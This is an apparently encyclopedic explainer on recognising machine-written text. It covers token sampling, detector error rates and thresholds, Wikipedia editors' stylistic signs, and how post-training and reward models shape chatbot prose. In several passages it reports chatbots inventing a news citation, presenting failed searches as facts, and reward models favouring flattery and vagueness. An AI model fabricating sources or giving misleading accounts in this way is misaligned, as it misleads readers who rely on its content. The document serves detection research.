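# Recognising machine-written text: its stylistic signs, the detection methods and their error rates

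## How machine text is produced and what a detection error is

Machine-written text is prose composed wholly or partly by a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of existing writing. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, trace research on detecting it back to at least 2019, when one group built a tool for spotting the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Interest in such tools grew after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, estimate that about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. Teachers, journal editors and conference organisers now run the texts they receive through detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote them. How far to trust the result depends on how the text was produced and on what counts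 as machine-written.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model uses the user's request and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the model outputs a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

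Barolo gives an example. After the words "The study found that", a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_m)=\prod_{k=1}^{m}P(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

The same formula applies to text that the model did not write. Anyone who can run a model can feed it an existing essay and calculate how surprising each word is. One family of detectors relies on a summary of that surprise called perplexity.

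The system still has to pick a token from the list of probabilities. Always taking the most likely one gives dull, repetitive prose, and the same prose on every run. If the system instead draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, odd tokens come up often enough to spoil the text, because there are so many of them, even though each is unlikely. The usual compromise is to adjust the probabilities before the draw, using a setting called temperature, $T$. The system raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results to add up to one. In Barolo's example, "participants" is at first about 2.7 times as likely as "students". At $T=0.5$ it is about 7.1 times as likely, and at $T=2$ only about 1.6 times. As *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) states, temperatures below 1 generally favour the probable tokens and temperatures above 1 favour the improbable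 ones. Some systems also discard the tail and draw only from the top few candidates. Users do not always control these settings. Barolo notes that GPT-5 replaced the temperature setting with one for "thinking effort".

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different text each time. A checker therefore can't look up an original, as it could with plagiarism, and has to judge the text by the pattern of its word choices.

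Training on prediction alone produces a base model, which treats a question as text to continue. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on sample requests paired with good answers. They then collect human preferences between rival answers, usually train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model to make answers people would prefer more probable. Both steps change the probabilities from which the model draws its words, which affects how easily its text is detected. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), base models and their post-trained versions continued the same human-written openings, and detectors flagged the post-trained continuations more often. The detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) was 97.33% accurate on a base model's text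 and 100% accurate on text from some post-trained versions.

### Authorship as a scale

About two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to modify the user's own text by editing, critiquing or translating it, according to a finding by Chatterji and colleagues quoted in *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025). David Deming, a co-author of the ChatGPT study, gave the Harvard Gazette (2025) examples such as cutting 1,000 words to 800 or translating a text into Farsi.

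So authorship is better thought of as a scale. At one end, a person chose every word. Next, a model has corrected the spelling and grammar of a person's draft. Much further along, the model has reworded every sentence, keeping only the person's ideas. At the far end, the person typed a request and the model wrote everything. Both middle cases are AI-edited text, even though they differ greatly.

Thai and colleagues, most of whom work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, collected 303 editing instructions, had language models apply them to human texts, and measured how far each result had moved from its original. Their main measure was cosine distance, which compares numerical summaries of two texts' meaning and is 0 when the texts are identical. The instruction "Fix any mistakes" changed a text very little, while "Make it more descriptive" kept the ideas but replaced much of the wording.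 The researchers counted a text as still human below a distance of 0.03, which they chose by looking at edits and judging which were too small to matter. They counted it as fully machine-written above 0.15, the value that best separated the heaviest edits from texts a model had written outright. Both thresholds are sensible, but another team could have chosen different ones.

Labelling each word as human or machine avoids the problem when a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, but not when a model paraphrases the person's paragraph. Thai and colleagues point out that even if the model swaps every word for a synonym, the thought is still the person's, and no single word can be assigned to one author or the other.

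Even the scale is a simplification. *MixDetect* (2026) separates how much of a text a model edited from how heavily it changed those parts, since light edits everywhere can add up to the same total as a few drastic ones. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) separate who supplied the content from who worded it. They built four matched versions of each text: the human original, a model's own text, the model's rewrite of the human original, and its rewrite of its own text. A student who had a model polish an original argument and a student who ran a generated essay through a humanizer, a program that disguises machine text, have both handed in mixed work, but few schools would treat them alike. Li, Sheng and colleagues argue for four classes of text on these grounds in *Beyond the Final Actor*.

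A yes-or-no verdict still requires a threshold somewhere on the scale, and no measurement can determine where. *SnapJudge* (2026) observes that for mixed texts, the right threshold depends on how much AI editing one is willing to accept. A professor may allow proofreading but forbid generated essays, while a writing competition may forbid both. Thai and colleagues tested detectors under each kind of rule, using the same texts. For the Pangram detector, which scores texts from 0 to 1, the best threshold was 0.001 for catching any AI involvement and 0.998 for catching only fully generated text. Accuracy also differed between the two tasks, at 80.7% for the first and 92.3% for the second.

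Researchers often don't state how much of a text a machine must have written for it to count as machine text. Geng and Poibeau collected competing definitions, one of which includes anything a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". By that definition, a letter written by a person counts if a machine corrected its commas. Dycke and colleagues, cited by Perrone and Romano, treat the minimum share of machine-written tokens as an explicit setting and warn that datasets that leave it implicit test detectors on incompatible questions.

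### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A detector will make mistakes even when everyone agrees on where to draw the line between human and machine-written text, and every text is wholly one or the other. Typically, it computes a score for each text and flags the text as machine-written when the score passes a chosen threshold. The figures below are invented, for a detector that has scored 100 texts of each kind.

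| Detector's score | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 9 | 30 |
| Above 0.8 | 1 | 60 |

Put the threshold at 0.5. The detector flags 10 of the 100 human texts, so its false-positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly flagged, is 10%. It flags 90 of the machine texts, which makes its true-positive rate 90%. The 10 machine texts it misses give a false-negative rate of 10%, and the last two rates always add up to 100%. *WaveDetect* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

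$$\text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{TPR}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$FP$ is the number of human texts that the detector flags, and $TN$ is the number it passes. $TP$ is the number of machine texts that it flags, and $FN$ is the number it misses.

Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts the number of human texts flagged from 10 to 1, so the false-positive rate drops to 1%. But the detector now misses 40 machine texts instead of 10. Both changes come from the threshold alone, since the detector gives each text the same score as before.

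To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table allows 10,000 pairings of one machine text with one human text. The machine text sits in the higher band in 8,640 of them and the lower band in 130. The other 1,230 pairs share a band, and counting each of those as half gives an AUROC of about 0.93. (The name, "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", comes from an equivalent definition: plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold and take the area under the curve.)

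A detector can have a good AUROC and still classify texts badly. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes one detector that separated human from machine text well on unfamiliar material but performed badly at its default threshold of 0.5. The threshold was in the wrong place, which is fixable. A second detector had an AUROC of only 0.806 on the same material. Its false positives came from real confusion between the two kinds of text, so moving the threshold would not have fixed the problem.

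*SENTRA* (2025) calls a threshold of 0.5 arbitrary. Its developers instead ran the detector on web pages from before GPT-2, which people had almost certainly written, and set the threshold to give the false-positive rate they wanted. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) did much the same with scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, setting the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of them. Many studies now report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is a more demanding measure than AUROC and more useful to anyone who has to act on the verdicts.

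False positives are kept so low because the two errors affect different people. As Nakajima and Mizuno describe, a researcher whose own writing is flagged may have to contest the verdict or lose the paper, whereas a missed machine text burdens the reviewers and editors who take it for the author's work. Their experiments also show that reducing one error can increase the other. They trained 23 detectors, each on abstracts rewritten by a different language model version, and flagged an abstract if any detector identified it as machine-written. This combined screen missed only 1.4% of the rewrites by the newest model, Meta's Muse-Glimmer, but falsely flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. When the researchers adjusted the combined screen to lower the false positive rate to around 1%, it missed about one in six of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

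Changing the threshold sometimes has less effect than the invented table suggests. Thai and colleagues found that Pangram gives nearly every text a score close to 0 or close to 1, so few scores fall in between. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged roughly 15% of unmodified research abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 80% of lightly edited ones, with little change between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. (The 15% is an upper bound on false positives, because some researchers may have used a model to write their "unmodified" abstracts.) Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 only increased the share of missed rewrites, from 10.5% to 13.5%. A university that wanted to permit light editing could not have done so by adjusting the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

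The probability that a particular flagged author used a model depends on both these rates and the base rate, which is the share of all checked texts that are machine-written.

### Three ways to recognise machine text

The oldest detection method is a reader's judgement that a text sounds machine-written. Readers have error rates, as programs do, and nobody has measured the false-positive rate of a teacher who accuses a student on a hunch.

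Another way is to have a program examine the finished text, which requires no help from whoever ran the language model. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) gives the simple example of counting words that models use more often than people do, and flagging a text where the count is high enough. More elaborate detectors measure how predictable the text is, or learn to tell human from machine writing using large collections of both.

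The remaining option is to add a watermark while the model is generating text. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that a matching test can later find. The test can measure how unlikely the pattern would be in unmarked text, which most detectors can't do. But it works only on text from models that add a watermark, and it requires the company running the model to cooperate and the tester to know how the company placed the mark.

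Whether machine text is recognisable depends on who is looking. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites evaluators who correctly identified as few as 32% of machine texts, while Geng and Poibeau point to evidence that people can learn to identify them accurately. A watermarked paragraph may look ordinary even to people who have learned to spot machine text, and still be easy to identify for anyone who has the test for the watermark.

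## The words, sentence patterns and structures that mark machine prose

Readers who recognise machine text by eye rely on habits of wording, layout and content that recur across texts. Volunteer editors on Wikipedia list these habits, with dated examples, in WikiProject AI Cleanup's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide they revise as new models appear. The project has tracked machine text on the site since late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. An October 2025 version of the guide, which FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) reproduces in part, describes patterns seen in many thousands of machine-written passages.

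The editors have a lot of experience, but they must often have judged a passage machine-written by its style, which makes their evidence partly circular. They also give no error rate for any single sign. The guide's evidence is stronger where the person who added the text admitted using a chatbot, or where researchers have since counted the same sign in other texts.

As of October 2026, the editors named five signs as the most common in new machine text, leaving aside a few unmistakable ones:

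- Leftover Markdown, the formatting code that chatbots produce. It marks bold type with asterisks, which Wikipedia's own code does not.
- Chatbot-style edit summaries, the short notes in which editors explain a change. A typical one promises a "neutral tone" and lists what the edit "preserved".
- Disclaimers about sources, for instance that a document "does not establish" some conclusion nobody had drawn.
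- Vague links between two things. A professor "was connected with science education" at a university where she simply taught science.
- Emphasis on who has covered a subject, with little about what the coverage contained.

The first two signs appear when people paste chatbot output into Wikipedia and would be little help with a printed essay, but the other three could turn up anywhere.

### Overused words

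The most famous sign is the word "delve", which ChatGPT used heavily in 2023 and early 2024. It became rarer later in 2024 and dropped off sharply in 2025, while other words stayed in use or replaced it. WikiProject AI Cleanup groups these words by the OpenAI model in use at the time.

| Period | Model | Some of the overused words |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4 | delve, tapestry, testament, intricate, meticulously |
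| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o | align with, fostering, showcasing, vibrant |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | GPT-5 | emphasizing, enhance, highlighting, showcasing |
| Mid-2026 onwards | GPT-6 | quietly, steady, practical, dependable, multifaceted |

The periods overlap. A passage on Somali cooking from May 2025 uses "tapestry" three times, along with "enduring testament" and "pivotal role", although "tapestry" was out of date by then according to the table. The last row has the weakest evidence, one website's review of one model. The editors also want readers to take the list literally, because a model that overuses "underscore" does not necessarily overuse its synonyms, and formal prose in general is not a sign of machine writing.

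Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, measured the overuse of words without knowing which texts were machine-written. Using more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word. They then compared the word's share in 2024 with the share projected from its trend in 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared in about 28 times as many abstracts as expected. Some words had jumped suddenly in earlier years, most obviously during the Covid pandemic, but they described subject matter, such as "respiratory". Nearly all the surplus words of 2024 were style words that could appear in an abstract on any topic.

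The surplus also sets a minimum on how many abstracts a model had written or edited. Suppose that at least one word from a chosen set should appear in a share $q$ of abstracts, and that the real share is $p$. The excess is

$$\delta = p - q$$

If language models are the only new influence on these words, then at least a share $\delta$ of all abstracts were written or edited with one. The true share is higher, because some machine-edited abstracts contain none of the chosen words. Kobak and colleagues estimate that the minimum for 2024 was 13.5% overall and 40% in some parts of the literature.

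Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, counted eight of the most inflated style words in Kobak's data in abstracts on medRxiv, a server where health researchers post papers before peer review. A language model had helped to draw up the original list, and two of its words were not in Kobak's data, so the figures here use a corrected list. At least one of the eight words appeared in 1.97% of abstracts before ChatGPT's release and in 7.52% afterwards. "Underscore" rose from 0.73% to 4.60%, but "delve" rose only from 0.01% to 0.13%, so a reader who looked only for "delve" would have missed nearly all of the increase.

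### Sentence patterns

Machine prose also has habits of sentence structure, such as denying something nobody had suggested in order to assert something else. A Wikipedia article of May 2025 called a self-portrait by the artist Yayoi Kusama "not a mirror but a portal". Recent output often puts the denial second, as in an article of October 2026 that described a piece of software as a bridge to existing tools "rather than a replacement" for them.

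Models also group things in threes. A June 2026 edit to an article about an animated film described the film as having "contemporary values, modern aesthetics, and digital animation technology". Human speechwriters do this too, so the editors give the sign more weight where few people would bother with a flourish, such as edit summaries.

Machine prose also tends to end sentences with an "-ing" clause that comments on the fact just stated. In June 2023, someone added a sentence to the article on Douéra, an Algerian town, saying that the town lies close to the capital, "further enhancing its significance as a dynamic hub of activity and culture". The clause sounds like analysis but adds no information about Douéra.

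A less conspicuous habit is avoiding "is". An August 2023 edit to one article replaced the statement that a gallery was an art association's exhibition arm with one that it "serves as" the association's exhibition space. Geng and Trotta, in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024), found that "is" and "are" became more than 10% rarer in academic writing in 2023, after years with no major change. When they had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, revise 10,000 abstracts, it also reduced the use of both words, the same change they had found in academic writing.

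In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) gave each model the opening of a human text, asked it to continue, and compared the grammar of the continuation with that of what the person had written next. This kept subject and genre the same. The post-trained models used present participle ("-ing") clauses two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("development", "awareness"), one and a half to two times as often.

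The models included both the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3. The base models' output was much closer to the human texts, so most of the difference appears during post-training rather than when a model first learns from human prose.

Repetition is harder to notice because it builds up only over many pages. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared a ChatGPT-generated "memoir" with the opening of *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American historian's autobiography, using about 31,000 words of each. Massaro divided the number of different four-word sequences in each text by the total number, so a text that never repeated a four-word sequence would score 100%. The autobiography scored 98.9% and the memoir 75.6%. The memoir contains "despite these challenges" 16 times and "as an AI" 110 times, whereas Adams's most common three-word sequence, "he could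 not", appears 22 times.

Comparing one early chatbot book with one admired stylist is an uneven test, and a chatbot's memoir is likely to mention AI often. Massaro therefore ran the same count on two mixed collections of eight million words each. The human collection scored 88.7% and the machine one 68.8%. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 870 times in the human texts and 2,787 times in the machine texts. Some of that gap may arise because several models answering similar prompts tend to write about the same things. But the difference runs in the same direction in both comparisons. The curves for human and machine text were similar for single words and diverged as the phrases got longer.

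### Punctuation, formatting and the shape of a document

The em dash, the long dash that sets off part of a sentence, has attracted more suspicion than any other punctuation mark. Czuma tested whether it had become more common in scientific papers, and registered the analysis plan in advance. The study used medRxiv because PubMed, the largest index of medical papers, preserves typographic punctuation in only about 0.6% of abstracts. It examined the first versions of 69,632 papers posted from 2020 to 2025, focusing on the Discussion section, where authors interpret their results at some length.

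The share of Discussions containing at least one em dash rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release to 11.58% afterwards. Nearly all of the increase came after 2023, when the yearly share was still 4.4%. It rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. The number of em dashes per Discussion, adjusted for length, rose 3.3-fold after the release.

Two checks make it unlikely that the rise in em dashes came from an existing trend or a change in medRxiv's software. Czuma split the years before ChatGPT at an arbitrary date and found a negligible difference of 0.13 percentage points between the halves. If the software had started inserting em dashes, they should also have spread through the Acknowledgments, where the share only rose from 0.22% to 0.46%. The timing fits the spread of chatbots among researchers, but a study of this design can't prove that they caused the rise.

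Other typographic signs are weaker. ChatGPT and DeepSeek usually produce curly quotation marks, but so do Microsoft Word and Apple's operating systems. Gemini and Claude usually produce straight ones. Machine text often capitalises every main word in a heading, as do many house styles. Lists in which each item opens with a bold label and a colon are more distinctive. A December 2025 addition about Navipet, a town in India, listed the town's road plans under the labels "Route Details", "Bypasses and Improvements" and "Timeline and Impact".

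The structure of a whole document can follow a formula too. Many machine-written Wikipedia articles end with a section on challenges, which opens with praise, acknowledges some difficulties and closes with optimism. An April 2024 edit on Korattur, a district of Chennai, began, "Despite its industrial and residential prosperity, Korattur faces challenges typical of urban areas", and ended with the district continuing "to thrive". Older models also often closed a section by restating it after "In summary" or "Overall", which Wikipedia editors now class as a historical sign. The challenges section has lasted longer, and the editors' examples include one from July 2026.

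### General claims in place of facts

The signs in the content matter most to an encyclopedia because they affect what readers learn. WikiProject AI Cleanup gives the example of an "inventor of the first train-coupling device" who becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry", a description that could fit hundreds of people instead of one. The editors attribute the change to models' tendency to produce whatever is statistically likely, since praise for famous people is common in the training text and any particular fact about one of them is rare.

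Edits about institutions and animals show the same pattern. A September 2024 edit described the founding of Catalonia's statistics office as "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". A July 2024 edit stated that a fish from Lake Malawi had no specific conservation assessment, then called the general health of the lake "crucial" to its survival, which may well be true but applies to every fish in the lake.

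Text from newer models is less gushing. From 2025 on, it more often describes a subject's press coverage to show that the subject matters. An August 2025 edit about a pancake restaurant in Adelaide said that ABC News had mentioned it in reports of nearby incidents, and presented this as proof of its standing as a late-night venue. The news story cited for the sentence did not exist. By 2026, models were also replacing plain facts with vague associations. A July 2026 draft said that a musician "became associated with musical education" in a Belgian town, before adding that he taught the violin there.

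Disclaimers show most clearly how the signs change from one generation of chatbots to the next. In 2023, a chatbot might state that its information ended at its "last knowledge update", or warn that something was "important to note". Once chatbots could search the web, they started to present failed searches as facts about the world. A March 2025 edit on Studniční hora, a Czech mountain, described information about its animals as "limited in the provided search results", followed by a guess at what the animals might be. Since the middle of 2026, chatbots have tended to tell the reader how to treat a claim. That August, someone who disclosed using either ChatGPT or Claude added that a story of miraculous suspension "should be treated as religious tradition". The editors had hardly ever seen this kind of disclaimer before July 2026, so in an older edit it suggests a human writer.

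### Why a sign can be strong evidence about a corpus and weak evidence about one text

Kobak and colleagues showed that at least 13.5% of a year's abstracts had a model's help, but their method could not identify any single one of those abstracts with confidence. In an invented example, a teacher has 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, and a certain word appears in 10% of the machine-written essays and 1% of the human ones. The word then appears in 19 essays, compared with 10 if humans had written them all, but 9 of those 19 are human-written.

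| | Essays | Essays with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 100 | 10 |
| Human-written | 900 | 9 |

Nineteen essays contain the word, ten written by machines and nine by people. An essay with the word therefore has a 53% chance of being machine-written, compared with 10% before the teacher checked for it. If the teacher accused all nineteen students, nine of the accusations would be false. The word is also absent from 90 of the 100 machine-written essays.

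The chance that an essay containing the word is machine-written depends on the base rate, even though the word is equally characteristic of machines whatever the base rate. If half of the 1,000 essays were machine-written, the word would appear in 50 of those and 5 of the human ones, and the chance would be 91%. If only 20 were machine-written, it would be about 17%.

Now suppose that a researcher has 100,000 essays with the original mix. If people had written all of them, about 1,000 would contain the word, give or take a few dozen by chance. The actual number would be about 1,900, which is far too many to be explained by chance. The researcher could also calculate the share of machine text. The word's frequency is 0.9 percentage points higher than in human writing, and it would be 9 points higher if machines had written every essay, so a tenth of the essays must be machine-written. The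 researcher doesn't need to know who wrote any particular essay, because the expected 1,000 already includes people who happen to like the word, and their number is predictable in a large collection. A teacher with one essay can't tell whether its author is one of those people.

Signs of machine writing are often weak, and the em dash is an example. Czuma reports that in 2025, 32.1% of medRxiv papers with declared AI use had an em dash in the Discussion, compared with 19.9% of the rest. If a paper were equally likely to come from either group, finding an em dash there would raise the chance of declared AI use from 50% to only 62%. The real difference between users and non-users is probably larger, because some authors in the second group will have used AI without declaring it. But more than two-thirds of the papers with declared AI use had no em dash in the Discussion, so a test based on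 this sign would miss them.

Length also matters, because most short essays won't contain a given marker phrase, whoever wrote them. At the rates Massaro found, and if the phrase were spread evenly, "one of the most" would appear in about 16% of 500-word essays written by a machine and about 5% of those written by a person.

The Decoder notes that the Wikipedia guide recommends looking for several signs together, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose that a second word is also ten times as frequent in machine text and occurs independently of the first. At the original base rate of 10%, an essay with both words would have a 92% chance of being machine-written. But only one machine essay in a hundred would contain both, and the assumption of independence is generous, because someone who likes that register may use both "underscore" and "pivotal". A combination of unrelated signs, such as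 an invented reference and a stray piece of Markdown, is better evidence than five words from the same list.

### What happens once a sign is well known

A sign depends on the gap between how often machines and people use something, and either side can move. Makers of chatbots can train a habit out. OpenAI tried to suppress em dashes in GPT-5.1, which it released in November 2025. The version of the guide that FlowingData reproduced a month earlier still described the mark as a current habit of language models. A year later, WikiProject AI Cleanup had moved it to the historical signs, with the dates 2022 to September 2026. The editors cite The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026), which found in July 2026 that, of the leading models, only Claude used more em dashes than professional writers, while ChatGPT used fewer. Compared with a professional's prose, then, an em dash was now slight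 evidence *against* ChatGPT. (The guide also claims that the newest models avoid the mark altogether, but the support for that is thin.)

In the example of the 1,000 essays, suppose that training cuts the share of machine-written essays that contain the word from 10% to 2%. Two machine essays and nine human ones would now contain it, so the chance that an essay with the word is machine-written would fall from 53% to 18%. A teacher who still treated the word as a sign of machine writing would be wrong about four times in five.

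People can also narrow the gap between human and machine writing by picking up a model's vocabulary, and some evidence suggests they already do. If the word spread from 1% to 3% of human essays while its frequency in machine essays stayed the same, 27 human essays and 10 machine essays would contain it, and the chance that an essay with the word was machine-written would drop to 27%. This also weakens the corpus method. Kobak and colleagues measured a surplus over the frequencies of 2021 and 2022. Once people use "underscore" more often in their own writing, their abstracts add to that surplus, so it no longer gives a minimum for machine involvement.

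The share of medRxiv Discussion sections with an em dash stopped rising. It was 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025 and 20.9% in the first four months of 2026. Czuma's counts can't show whether newer models produced fewer em dashes or wary authors removed them.

An outdated sign can still help to find and date machine text from the years when it was current. The Wikipedia editors have noticed that the style of someone who relies on chatbots for years tends to change with each generation of models, and that someone who wrote the same way before November 2022 is less likely to be using one. Removing the signs does not make a text more accurate. An article without bold type or the word "tapestry" can still cite a news story that never existed, so the editors ask people not to treat the signs as the problem to be fixed.

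## Why language models write this way

Chatbots write so differently from people even though they are built from base models, which learn to predict text that people wrote. Reinhart and colleagues found that base models stay much closer to human grammar than their post-trained versions do, which suggests that post-training is the main cause. But post-training has several parts, and the base model's training text may matter too.

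### The registers of the training text

The simplest explanation is that chatbots copy a kind of prose that people write. Training data includes computer code, forum posts, fiction, advertising and much else, and a model learns which words tend to follow in each setting. Chatbot users mostly want something explained or analysed, so the answers resemble the formal, expository part of the data, where headings, lists and "in conclusion" are common. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, calls this "context shift" and proposes that some features also reinforce themselves, so that writing one bullet point makes another very likely.

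This would explain why chatbots sound like reports, but not why their reports differ from human ones. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* compared continuations by base and post-trained models across five genres, keeping genre and length the same. The Pangram detector flagged 9.2% of the base continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. Part of the gap came from differences in how the prompts were formatted for the two kinds of model. When the researchers gave three pairs of models identical prompts, the gap was still between 31 and 90 percentage points.

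A detector built to catch chatbots may fail to recognise base-model text, so the researchers also compared the texts without one. They measured the length of the runs of words that each continuation shared with a huge collection of text from before 2023. In all five genres, human continuations shared the longest runs, followed by those from base models and then those from post-trained models. If post-training had only steered models into a common human register, the post-trained models should have shared longer runs with human text than they did.

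### How raters' choices change word frequencies

Training on human preferences can turn a slight liking for a word into heavy overuse. The second model that developers train to predict human raters' choices is called a reward model. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that raters prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

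When developers adjust the language model to earn high scores, they add a penalty for straying from the model they started with. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to request $x$, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. The best possible trade-off is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains on the raters' choices directly, but aims at the same result.

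Training can turn a preference too slight for raters to notice into a difference that readers would notice. Suppose that two answers are equally good and the starting model is equally likely to give either, but raters choose the one containing "underscore" 52.4% of the time. The scores then differ by $\ln(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained model gives the answer with "underscore" 2.6 times as often as the other, and with $\beta$ at 0.05, 6.8 times as often.

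The 52.4% comes from an experiment by Juzek and Ward (2025), reported in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first looked for words that post-training might have made more common, by giving the opening halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to the base and post-trained versions of one of Meta's Llama 3.2 models and comparing the continuations. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the post-trained one, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

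This comparison can't separate preference training from the rest of post-training, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer the promoted words. They had the post-trained model write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts and removed any that contained notorious words such as "realm". From the rest, they picked 30 pairs that matched in length but differed greatly in their use of promoted words. Technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, so they recruited 400 people there, 90% of them in Africa. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more promoted words.

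The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of below 0.01 suggests. That test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for this, but its reported significance test compares the preference with zero rather than with the 50% expected if raters chose at random. By its own figures, 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which falls short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. The abstracts may also have differed in ways other than vocabulary. Raters chose the versions containing "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because they recognised it as a chatbot word.

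It is also unclear why raters would like these words. Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming an unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. They note that raters tend to be young and that nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots.

OpenAI had more direct evidence because it could inspect its own training. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A selectable "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed for this personality tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same task. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI found many example answers containing "goblin" in the data it used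 to train GPT-5.5. The reward served one feature and was not a general measure of what raters like, but it did create a verbal habit, and reusing a model's own output as training data probably helped to pass that habit on.

### What reward models get wrong

A reward model approximates raters' preferences imperfectly and can exaggerate them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement with the user. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite one answer to each of 100 questions to contain more of it, while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority choice of three people.

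The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, and in more than half of the comparisons on jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so people, on average, slightly disliked the features that the model favoured. With lists, however, people usually agreed with the models, which chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time.

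The errors may have come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the rated answer pairs used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon may often accompany expert answers, so a reward model could learn to treat it as a sign of quality. When the researchers added jargon to an answer without adding expertise, people liked the answer less than the training data implied.

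This is the best available explanation for the vague claims that Wikipedia's editors complain about. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less than specific ones because vague statements are harder to prove wrong. But the study used short English questions and open reward models, and commercial chatbots may have been trained with better ones. It also does little to explain why models use "tapestry" or the em dash so often.

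### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed that raters also have a general liking for familiar text. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour answers that a base model finds more probable, even when the answers are equally correct. Suppose that the reward is an answer's true quality $q$ plus a bonus for familiarity, whose weight is $\alpha$:

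$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+\alpha\log \pi_0(y\mid x)$$

Putting this into the earlier formula for the trained model gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, training raises each probability to a power greater than one, and the common answers crowd out the rare ones. Take three equally good ways to begin a story:

| | Opening A | Opening B | Opening C |
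|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Trained, $\alpha=\beta$ | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Trained, $\alpha=4\beta$ | 91.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |

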